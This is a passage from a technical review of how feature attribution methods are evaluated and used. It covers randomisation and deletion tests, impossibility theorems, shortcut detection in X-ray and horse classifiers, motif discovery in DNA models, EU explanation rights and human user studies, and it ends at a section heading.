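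The weight test is therefore useful for rejecting a method for a particular purpose, provided that someone checks why the method failed, but it is a poor way to rank the methods that pass. Hedström and colleagues proposed two fixes in 2024. The first averages maps over noisy copies of the input to reduce the effect of noise. The second measures how much more complex the map becomes after randomisation, instead of how similar it stays to the original.

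### Removing features and retraining

ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker, Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2018, is meant to separate the effect of losing evidence from the effect of an unfamiliar picture. The researcher computes maps for the whole dataset, deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every picture, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered pictures. Because the new network was trained on pictures with missing pixels, a large fall in accuracy suggests that the deleted pixels were informative.

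Sixt and colleagues report that in the original ROAR results, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did equally badly, and both did worse than deleting random pixels. ROAR therefore doesn't distinguish Integrated Gradients, which uses the last layers, from Guided Backpropagation, which largely ignores them.

ROAR's main weakness is that it tests a different network from the one that produced the maps. Suppose x1 and x2 are identical in every training example, and the original network uses only x1. A faithful map gives all the credit to x1. After ROAR deletes x1 and retrains, the new network learns to use x2 and is just as accurate, so the faithful map gets a poor score. ROAR measures how much information about the label exists only in the deleted features, and this may differ from how much the original network used those features.

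The shape of the deleted area can also reveal the correct class. If a map marks the exact outline of each handwritten digit, deleting the marked pixels leaves a hole in the shape of the digit, and the new network can recognize the digit from the hole. Accuracy then stays high even though the map was precise. ROAD (remove and debias), a later test, fills the holes in a way that makes their shape hard to detect, and it doesn't need retraining.

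### What should replace the deleted pixels?

Deletion and insertion scores don't require retraining, but both depend on what replaces the missing pixels. In the model of an investor's capital, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, with $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second, setting x1 to zero lowers the prediction by $105,000, and setting x2 to zero lowers it by $10,000. The deletion test then gives a better score to a method that ranks x1 first, such as gradient times input. If "removing" a feature instead means taking $1,000 off it, the prediction falls by $1,050 for x1 and by $10,000 for x2, and the plain gradient, which ranks x2 first, gets the better score.

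Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a general version for linear models. When zeros replace the features, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE all achieve the best possible deletion score. When the test adds random noise to the features instead, the best order depends only on the weights, and the paper names the plain gradient and SmoothGrad as the winners. (The noise in the proof lies between 0 and 1, so it raises the output wherever the weight is positive. The lowest deletion score then comes from the reverse of the gradient's order, but the paper is right that the input values no longer matter.)

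They also tested 11 replacements on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, using more than 15 attribution methods. The replacements included single values, noise, local averages and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking varied widely with the replacement, so someone could make a favoured method look good by choosing a replacement that suits it. Deletion was just as unstable on a vision transformer.

Insertion gave a much steadier ranking on the ResNet50, but for a bad reason. It starts from a picture made entirely of replacement pixels, and about 80% of its score came from pictures unlike anything in the training data, so it mostly rewards maps that quickly make the picture look normal again. Most of the deletion score came from pictures that were still fairly normal.

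Combining the two tests doesn't solve the problem. The Symmetric Relevance Gain is the insertion score minus the deletion score. Picard and colleagues found that its ranking also changed with the replacement when they included replacements that remove a lot of information.

A good replacement for the pixels would remove the evidence while keeping the picture similar to the network's training images. None of the usual replacements did both. Those that removed more information also made the picture less like the training images, and the network often still predicted some class confidently when every pixel had been replaced.

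A generative model can fill the deleted region with realistic content, but this fails when the network relies on the background. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow around them. The deletion test removes the snow first, and the generative model paints more snow in its place. When the test deletes the dog, the model may put snow there too, which adds to the evidence the test was supposed to remove.

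Picard and colleagues instead compute a separate "blank" image for each network. They adjust the image until all the activations entering the network's last layer are close to zero, so that layer receives no information. This gave a better trade-off than the usual replacements. But a piece of the blank image may still carry information when it sits next to pieces of a photograph, and the optimisation may not find the best blank image. Anyone running a deletion test should therefore try several replacements and name them.

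### Networks with a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by controlling what the network learns. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, one network learned to name the shape in the two-object pictures, and another learned to name the digit in the same pictures. The maps highlighted the object that determined each network's label and differed visibly from the maps of an untrained network. The D-RISE experiment used blue dots beside fire hydrants to control what the network learned, and the TCAV experiment used captions.

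FunnyBirds, by Hesse and colleagues, uses computer-generated birds with removable parts. A researcher can delete a beak or a wing, measure how far the network's score drops, and compare the drop with the attribution of that part. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the edited images resemble the training data.

These tests still need a check on what the network learned, such as its accuracy on pictures without captions in the TCAV experiment. A method that finds a simple planted signal may still fail when the network combines many weak clues.

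Shortcuts that nobody suspects are harder to find. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks to rely on planted artefacts. The explanation methods they tested were ineffective when the user didn't know which artefact to look for, especially if it was hard to see on a map, such as a blurred background. A visible tag in the corner of a scan is easier to find because a heatmap can highlight its location. The attribution methods also sometimes indicated reliance on an artefact that the network didn't use.

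### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines the common use of attributions to predict what a model would do if one feature changed. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would raise the chance of approval, or a hospital may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

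The main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and the usual form of SHAP. "Linear" here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone. The theorem concerns how the model's output behaves as one feature moves within a certain distance of its current value. For any two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling, no rule based only on the attributions can be guaranteed to tell them apart better than random guessing.

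The two conditions are that some of the baseline lies outside the range in which the feature varies, and that the set of possible models includes simple piecewise linear functions. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second condition.

A model with one input is enough to show the main idea of the proof. The input x is 2, the baseline is 0, and the user wants to know what happens as x moves between 1 and 3.

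| Model | Behaviour between 1 and 3 | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Integrated Gradients | Gradient at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x − 1) | Rises | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) | Flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1) | Falls | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Any complete method must give an attribution of f(2) − f(0), which is 1 for all three models, so the attribution can't show whether the output rises, falls or stays flat near 2. For models with more inputs, the proof adds up one such function per feature, and the attributions stay the same because the method is linear.

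Suppose the user answers "rises" with probability p on seeing an attribution of 1. The answer is correct with probability p for the rising model and 1 − p for the falling one. However carefully the user interprets the attribution, these two probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the user guessed by flipping a biased coin.

A feature can also have a large attribution where the model is flat. The model 100·ReLU(x) − 100·ReLU(x − 1) − 99 outputs 1 everywhere between 1 and 3, like the flat model in the table, but it outputs −99 at 0, so its attribution is 100. Neither a large attribution nor an attribution of zero therefore shows whether small changes to the feature affect the output.

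Completeness is part of the problem here because it ties the attributions to the output at the baseline, which can be far from the input and irrelevant to the user's question. The gradient at 2 doesn't depend on the baseline, and it differs between the three models.

The theorem concerns guarantees that must hold for every model in the set, but trained networks may rarely resemble the models that break them, so Bilodeau and colleagues also study average cases. In one example, f(x) = a·x² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. The input is 1, and the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. The average of x² over the baselines is 0.64, so the attribution is a·(1 − 0.64) − 1, or 0.36a − 1, while the gradient is 2a − 1. The two have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens 31% of the time.

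They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five with tables of measurements and three with images. For individual features, they tried to predict whether raising or lowering the value would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. They found the true answers by raising and lowering the feature's value by up to 10% of its range and running the network each time.

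SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was near chance. The image result matters less in practice because the features were single pixels, and few people use a heatmap to predict the effect of changing one pixel.

### What the theorems leave untouched

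Integrated Gradients still divides up the change in output from the baseline, by definition, but Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this division doesn't show how the output responds to changes near the input. Sarpong and Commey describe the result more broadly than the proof supports, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

The plain gradient reliably answers that question if the changes are small enough. It can fail for larger changes, as saturation in the three-input network showed. Linear models don't have this problem, because their behaviour is the same everywhere. The theorem doesn't cover methods that are not complete, such as RISE and Grad-CAM, so it isn't evidence for or against them.

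Running the model on changed inputs also works, since the user then observes the behaviour directly. A single feature takes few runs to test. Suppose a 5% change in the feature can move the output by at least 1%, and the output never changes faster than the feature. The output then differs from its original value in at least a fifth of that 5% range, so 11 random trials will detect the effect about 91% of the time. The number of runs needed rises very quickly when several features change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten pixels of a watermark require roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90% without false alarms.

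Another impossibility result concerns features that carry nearly the same information. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, checked by computer in Lean, that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" has another meaning here, which is that the ranking puts every pair of features in order. Suppose x1 and x2 are near copies, and training can produce a network that relies on either one. A faithful ranking puts x1 first for one network and x2 first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves x1 and x2 unranked. This matters to a scientist who wants to learn about the data, since retraining the network could reverse the order.

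### Do the tests agree with one another?

Quantus, a Python library by Hedström, Weber and colleagues, packages many of these tests so that a user can run them on one network and one set of maps. It groups them into families. Binder and colleagues, three of whom also worked on Quantus, describe five of these families, and the sixth consists of tests of axioms. Each family rewards a desirable property, but a useless map can have that property too:

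| Family | What a good score means | A useless map that would score well |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Changing the highest-ranked features changes the output most | One that exploits the network's reaction to strange pictures |
| Robustness | Similar inputs get similar maps | The same map for every input |
| Localisation | The attributions fall on the object that people marked | A drawing of the object, made without the network |
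| Complexity | Only a few features get large attributions | One pixel, chosen at random |
| Randomisation | The map changes when the weights do | Fresh random noise each time |
| Axioms | The map satisfies a property such as completeness | The whole change in output, assigned to one random pixel |

The six families of tests can conflict. Smoothing a map tends to make it more robust, but noisier maps do better on the weight test. In one set of experiments, Guided Backpropagation did badly on randomisation and well on faithfulness. Averaging the six families' scores would hide such conflicts, so it is better to choose the test that fits the intended use. For example, a developer who wants to know why a network chose one class over another should first check that the maps for the two classes differ.

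OpenXAI is another evaluation library, and Xplique can compute deletion and insertion scores. MetaQuantus tests how reliable the evaluation metrics are.

The rankings from 2018 to 2020, based mostly on Inception v3, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, are now mainly of historical interest, but more recent work hasn't produced an agreed replacement. Wan and colleagues list the lack of unified metrics among the problems that surveys agree on, and Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks still reach incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. In a 2026 comparison by Nishankar and colleagues, the ranking of the methods changed with the network's architecture. Running a few tests on the network in question is therefore more reliable than using a published ranking.

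All these tests also assume that nobody has tampered with the model or the input. Tampering can change an attribution map while leaving the predictions almost unchanged, so a reassuring map is weak evidence about the model if it comes from someone with an interest in the result.

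## How do developers and scientists use the outputs?

Developers mostly use explanations to look for faults in a model, and scientists use them to find patterns that a model has learned from data. In both cases an attribution only suggests a hypothesis. The attribution becomes evidence when someone changes the input, the training data or, in biology, the DNA of a living cell, and sees the expected effect.

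### The photographer's tag

A model takes a shortcut when it relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in its data but has no real connection to it. Researchers also call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compares two image classifiers, a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, on a collection of 9,963 photographs. The Fisher vector classifier is an older kind of model that summarises small patches of an image statistically. The two were almost equally good at recognising horses, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older model.

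The network's LRP maps marked the horse and rider, while the older model's maps marked the lower left corner of some pictures. About a fifth of the horse pictures have a photographer's source tag in that corner. The test pictures had the same tags as the training pictures, so the accuracy figures did not show that the older model was relying on the tag.

The researchers then removed the tag from a horse picture. The older model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the older model classified the car as a horse. These two edits are the main evidence that the older model relied on the tag, because adding or removing it changed the model's answer.

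Lapuschkin and colleagues first noticed the tag by looking at individual maps, which is too slow for a whole dataset, so they developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). It computes an LRP map for every picture in a class, shrinks the maps to the same small size, and groups similar ones for a person to look at. For horses, SpRAy produced four groups, which showed horses with riders; hurdles and other riding equipment; tags in upright pictures; and tags in wide pictures.

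SpRAy also found a shortcut, this time in the neural network, that people had missed when they inspected the maps by hand. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips of sky, and the network had learned to use them. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

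### COVID-19 models and the edges of the X-ray

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way as several published COVID-19 detectors. The positive X-rays came from a public collection of 408 images, many cropped from scientific articles, and the negative ones came from one American hospital's collection of 112,120. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

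The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost about half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. This drop indicated a problem but didn't identify its cause. Performance also dropped for simpler models, and for the original networks when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it.

DeGrave and colleagues made attribution maps with Expected Gradients, using COVID-negative X-rays as the baselines, and the maps suggested a cause. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the image edges, the shoulders, and the small markers that label the left or right side of the body. The style of these markers differed between the two sources.

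To test the markers, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image, which divides the odds by about 280. They rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million.

Pasting anything into an X-ray might change a network's output, so they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. The reported p-values imply that none of these patches had a larger effect than the marker on the positive image, and only four did on the negative image. Moving the shoulders to the top of a negative image, where they tend to be in positive images, raised the log-odds by 6.57, a larger effect than all but four of 1,000 random patches.

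Testing on outside data alone would not have been enough. DeGrave and colleagues found that, even in images from new hospitals, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, so a model that used either as a shortcut could still do well there.

People can also miss a shortcut on a map if it affects the whole image, as the controlled tests in the previous section showed. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* examines the data instead, using models called "detectives" that each detect one feature, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate the positive X-rays from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available dataset, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. It shows which shortcuts a model could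 learn, but not whether a particular model uses them.

### Repairing the model

Once developers confirm a shortcut, the most direct repair is to remove it from the data and retrain the model. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) uses attributions to choose which parts of the training data to remove. The retrained model consistently beat the original on test data in which the shortcut no longer predicted the class, and performed nearly as well as one trained on clean data.

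Retraining can be expensive and requires the full training set. Reveal2Revise, which Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, extend and test on four medical datasets, usually adjusts the existing model instead. It has four steps:

1. Group the model's explanations and ask an expert whether any unusual group reflects an artefact, such as a ruler beside a skin lesion.
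2. Compute a CAV for the artefact from a few examples. Rank the other images by how strongly their activations point in that direction, have a person check the top ones, and recompute the CAV with the corrected labels.
3. Change the model so that it relies less on the artefact.
4. Add the artefact to test images of every class and measure the accuracy again.

The image artifacts that developers find depend on which LRP relevances they group. In a model for detecting skin cancer, grouping the relevance maps of the input images revealed the black circle that a microscope leaves in the same place around every picture, but not rulers, which can appear anywhere. Grouping the relevances inside the network revealed both.

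Two methods for the third step use the CAV directly. RR-ClArC trains the model a little further with an added penalty, which in one version is

λ · (∇h(a) · v)²

The part in brackets is TCAV's sensitivity to the artefact, and λ sets how strongly training pushes it toward zero. P-ClArC can work without further training. It changes the activations a while the model runs:

a′ = a − ((a − z) · v) · v

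Here z is a reference activation from images without the artefact. The formula gives every image's activation the same component along the artefact's direction as z.

This can also remove useful information. In an earlier example with two units, one responding to triangles and the other to red, the CAV for "red" was (0.6, 0.8). For a red triangle with activations (2, 1) and a reference of (0, 0), P-ClArC changes the activations to (0.8, −0.6). The triangle unit loses 60% of its activation, although the aim was to remove only the colour. Pahde and colleagues call this "collateral damage".

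They report that all the repair methods they tested improved accuracy on images with an inserted artefact. TCAV scores and the share of relevance on the artefact also fell. The accuracy gain is better evidence that the repair worked, at least for RR-ClArC, because that method's penalty directly reduces the sensitivity that TCAV measures.

### Which repairs work?

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared five repair methods in difficult conditions. Most of their datasets had only 1,000 images, and the shortcut matched the class in 98% of them. That left eight training images for each combination that broke the pattern, such as a smiling face with the "wrong" watermark.

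Two of the methods, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) and Group DRO, don't use explanations. DFR retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group, and Group DRO gives more weight to the groups on which the model does worst. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) generates slightly altered images that change the model's answer, then asks a teacher whether the class has really changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the image to the training data with its original label.

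The table shows accuracy averaged over the groups, so rare combinations count as much as common ones. A model that relies entirely on the shortcut would score 50% on the first three datasets.

| Dataset and shortcut | Before repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling faces, watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
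| Blond hair, gender | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Tissue slides, colour cast (one-sided version) | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Follicles, size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD came first in six of the nine settings that Delzer and Bender tested, but Bender helped invent the method, and the "teacher" was a model trained on balanced data rather than a human expert. DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse images that the model had already learned. On one version of the tissue slides, neither CFKD nor RR-ClArC helped.

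The other four methods require labels showing which images contain the shortcut. The results in the table are based on perfect labels, which developers rarely have. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the tests with labels from SpRAy, which worked reliably only for the simple squares. In one group of 30 faces that SpRAy had picked out by their watermark, only 20% of the labels were right. SpRAy produced no usable labels for gender. On the follicle images, RR-ClArC with SpRAy's labels scored 68.8%, lower than the unrepaired model.

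SpRAy sometimes found a different shortcut from the one the researchers had planted. It grouped some tissue slide images by a black bar that happened to appear in only one class. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) adds that attribution methods can miss other kinds of faulty behaviour, such as sensitivity to geometric changes in the image.

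### From DNA letters to motifs

Genomics researchers often want to know what a model has learned because the underlying biology is unknown. Cells control their genes partly with transcription factors, proteins that attach to short patterns in DNA called motifs. A network can learn to predict from a DNA sequence where a given factor attaches. DeepLIFT then gives each letter in the sequence an attribution, but researchers still have to identify the motifs from thousands of scored sequences.

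*Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)* (Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues, 2018) describes a program, TF-MoDISco, that turns importance scores for DNA sequences into motifs. The program adds up the scores in a window that slides along each sequence, and keeps the windows with totals too large to be likely by chance. Scores from shuffled DNA can be used to estimate the totals expected by chance. The program takes the strongest window, widens it, discards windows that overlap it by more than half, and repeats. It then groups the resulting pieces, called seqlets, and combines each group into a motif.

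Grouping requires a good measure of similarity. Shrikumar and colleagues give an example with three rows of scores:

- A: −1, −1, −2, 4, −1, −1, −1
- B: 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0
- C: −1, −1, −2, 0, −1, −1, −1

A matches B at one position and C at six, but its correlation is 0.98 with B and only 0.87 with C because the one large value dominates. TF-MoDISco instead uses a "continuous Jaccard" similarity. At each position, it takes the smaller of the two magnitudes and makes it negative if the scores have opposite signs. It then divides the sum of these values by the sum of the larger magnitudes. The resulting similarity is 4/11, or 0.36, for A and B and 7/11, or 0.64, for A and C.

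An older approach looked at individual filters in the network's first layers. A network often spreads one motif over several filters, so each filter may show only part of it. Attributions combine the effects of all the filters.

### Testing a motif in living cells

Biologists can test such a result, as Avsec and colleagues showed in 2021 with BPNet. The network predicts, letter by letter, where transcription factors attach to DNA in mouse stem cells. Using DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco, the researchers found that motifs for the factor Nanog tend to be spaced at multiples of about ten letters, roughly one turn of the DNA helix. The model also predicted that another factor, Sox2, helps Nanog attach much more than Nanog helps Sox2.

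They tested the second finding by using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change a few letters of DNA in living cells. Destroying a Sox2 motif weakened the binding of Nanog nearby, while destroying a Nanog motif had little effect on Sox2. The experiment provided evidence that the effect occurs in cells, whereas the network alone might only have learned a correlation in the binding data.

*MEPP* also supports the spacing, using a method that doesn't explain a neural network. It analysed more than three million sequences around Nanog motifs and found that nearby Sox2 motifs were linked to Nanog binding at intervals of about ten letters. Both results come from binding measurements in mouse stem cells, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a laboratory test would be.

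The motifs that researchers find also depend on which output they explain. *Widespread low-affinity motifs enhance chromatin accessibility and regulatory potential in mESCs* used one type of model to predict where five factors bind and another to predict how accessible the DNA is to proteins. Explanations of the binding model yielded motifs for all five factors, but explanations of the accessibility model yielded none for Nanog. A reader who saw only the second result might wrongly conclude that Nanog has no motif.

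### What current DNA models use

Scientists still regularly use DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco. For *JASPAR 2026*, a new edition of a public motif database, researchers trained a separate BPNet model on each set of human binding data and ran both tools on the results. They kept patterns that had independent support from experiments outside living cells, which left 353 motif patterns for 240 transcription factors.

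*ChromBPNet* applies TF-MoDISco to a model of DNA accessibility and reports 41 to 60 distinct motifs in each of five human cell lines. The enzymes used to measure accessibility cut some DNA sequences more readily than others, and a model trained on the raw data would learn this preference too. ChromBPNet models the preference separately, so that the remaining attributions are more likely to reflect the cell rather than the enzyme.

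Researchers also use attributions to compare models. *Refining sequence-to-activity models by increasing model resolution* ran DeepLIFT on an older and a newer model of immune cells and found 23 groups of motifs that appeared significantly more often in the newer model's attributions. The comparison used 1,082 sequences chosen because the newer model predicted them better, so the result helps explain that advantage but does not measure how common it is.

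*Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (2026) presents a much larger model, which reads a million DNA letters at once and predicts thousands of measurements, including gene expression. The code described in Google DeepMind's *Access AlphaGenome on Hugging Face* offers two perturbation methods, variant scoring and in silico mutagenesis. Variant scoring compares the model's predictions with and without a particular mutation. In silico mutagenesis changes each letter in turn to each of the other three. Covering all one million letters would take three million runs, so users normally test a short stretch.

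These methods suit geneticists, who usually start with a known mutation and want to know what it does. For example, AlphaGenome predicted that certain mutations linked to leukaemia create a new "on" switch near the gene *TAL1*, which earlier experiments had observed, according to *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*.

Model predictions do not always agree with experiments. *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* tested 166 DNA variants in the laboratory and found that 29 changed the activity of the surrounding sequence. AlphaGenome's predicted changes in RNA had a correlation of only −0.17 with the measured effects and were hardly better than chance at separating the 29 variants from the others. The laboratory test used DNA fragments outside their normal place in the genome, which may explain part of the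 mismatch. Still, running a model on an altered sequence shows only how the model's output changes, and an experiment is needed to find out whether the cell responds the same way.

### A chemistry test with a known answer

In *Using attribution to decode binding mechanism in neural network models for chemistry*, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2019) tested Integrated Gradients on tasks where the true rule was known. They invented rules for which molecules "bind" to a protein, based on the chemical fragments each molecule contained, and trained networks on molecules labelled by these rules. They then used Integrated Gradients to score how much each atom contributed to a network's prediction.

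Some networks classified every test molecule correctly, but their attributions pointed to the wrong atoms. Either the attributions or the networks could have been at fault. The researchers used the attributions to design altered molecules, which the networks misclassified, confirming that the networks had learned something other than the true rule. A chemist who had trusted the perfect accuracy would have learned a false mechanism. The researchers recommend training a network on made-up labels that follow the suspected mechanism, and checking whether the attributions recover it, before studying real data.

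### Who uses explanations at work?

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at around 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020). Most of the explanations in use were for the organisations' own machine learning engineers, who used them to debug models. Few reached the people affected by the models' decisions. The interviews predate the spread of large language models, so the proportions may have changed.

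An engineer can follow up a strange attribution by editing an input or retraining the model, as in the horse and COVID-19 cases, but a customer who receives the same attribution in a letter can do neither. An organisation that puts a heatmap in a model's documentation should therefore also record how its engineers checked it.

### Could an attribution map satisfy the law?

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that organisations base on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used for credit scoring or hiring. The right applies only when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements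 of the decision.

Under the Act's original timetable, this right was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, so anyone relying on the right should check the current timetable. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already covers fully automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case from Austria, where a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of how her data had actually been used. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not.

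An attribution map alone probably can't meet either standard. It doesn't show the AI system's role in the procedure, such as whether an employee reviewed the score or what score was needed for approval. Attributions for named features, such as income and existing debt, could help describe the main elements of a decision. The organisation would also have to state the baseline, such as the average applicant or a typical successful one.

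The limits that Bilodeau and colleagues proved also make attributions a poor way to tell people what would have changed the result. Before a bank tells an applicant that another €5,000 of income would have led to approval, it should run the model again with the higher income.

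## Do the explanations help the people who read them?

An explanation can be faithful and still leave its reader with a wrong idea of the model. Researchers therefore also measure how well people do a task with an explanation, ideally comparing them with a group that does the same task without one.

### Picture or caption?

The TCAV paper includes an early experiment of this kind, using its captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. Kim and colleagues hired 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Each person judged one of two networks, trained either with captions that always named the right class or with random captions. They saw four pictures at a time, along with attribution maps from Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad, and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network.

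People correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. For cabs, both networks relied more on the picture, but people who judged the first network thought the caption mattered more, and those who judged the second saw no difference. Whenever one type of map led people to the right answer, the other type did not.

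Nobody did the same task with TCAV scores, so the experiment is evidence against the maps but doesn't show that people do better with TCAV.

### Predicting the network's answers

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used this idea to test explanations with 1,150 people. Participants studied five pictures with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures, and did this three times. Some also saw explanation maps while studying, while a control group saw maps that mark eye-catching areas without using the network. Nobody saw a map during the tests, so a map couldn't give the answer away.

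The table shows the percentage of answers that people predicted correctly in the last test:

| Map shown while studying | Husky or wolf | Two leaf families | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Made without the network | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Plain gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Gradient times input | 67.9 | 79.5 | 62.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
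| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

Over all three tests, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly helped with huskies and wolves. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped with leaves, and none of the methods helped with foxes.

The husky network had learned to use the background, such as snow or grass, so a map that marks the snow reveals nearly the whole rule. For two similar foxes, a map might show that the ears mattered but not whether the network responded to their being pointed or broad. Colin and colleagues describe this as showing "where" but not "what". They found that maps helped less when the regions marked in the two classes looked more alike. This explanation is plausible, but with only three tasks, some other difference between the tasks could be the cause.

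Faithfulness scores from the deletion test did not predict which maps would help people, and the relationship may even have been slightly negative.

### Spotting a wrong answer

In many real uses, a person has to decide whether to accept a model's answer. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) gave this task to 320 lay people. Everyone saw a picture, the classifier's label and its confidence score. Most also saw one of four extras: a Grad-CAM map, a map from Extremal Perturbation (which searches for the pixels that best support the label), a map of the picture's main object made without the classifier, or the three most similar training pictures with the same label. The researchers dropped plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP after a pilot study because their maps were too noisy to be useful.

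The classifier was right about only a third of the test pictures. Another third were ordinary mistakes, and the rest were adversarial examples. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions:

| Shown in addition to the confidence score | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Main-object map | 72.1 | 61.7 |
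| Three similar pictures | 76.1 | 57.2 |

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated the results for ordinary ImageNet pictures, where the classifier is usually right. Decisions were correct 80.8% of the time with an automatic confidence cut-off, 84.8% when people saw confidence scores, and up to 88.8% when they also saw heatmaps. But the main-object map, which contains no information about the classifier, helped about as much as the other heatmaps, so some of the benefit may come from drawing attention to the object rather than from explaining the classifier.

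*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021, led by a different Kim from the TCAV paper) reports 19 studies with 950 people in total. In one, people saw bird pictures, each with a Grad-CAM map for the network's prediction. They believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. The study had no group without maps, so it doesn't show how much of this trust the maps caused.

In a harder task, people saw a map for each of four possible classes, without the class names, and had to choose the correct class. With Grad-CAM, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the network's prediction was right and 26.4% when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

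The BagNet network adds up the values in a heatmap for each class and picks the class with the highest total, so its heatmaps are faithful by design. A reader only has to find the reddest heatmap to know the prediction. Surprisingly, people looking at bird pictures managed this 50.4% of the time when BagNet was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, because the top few heatmaps looked so similar.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales and for hiding information that the models use. These objections mainly affect HIVE's results for networks that compare images with stored example patches, not its results for heatmaps.

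### How a heatmap can raise confidence but not accuracy

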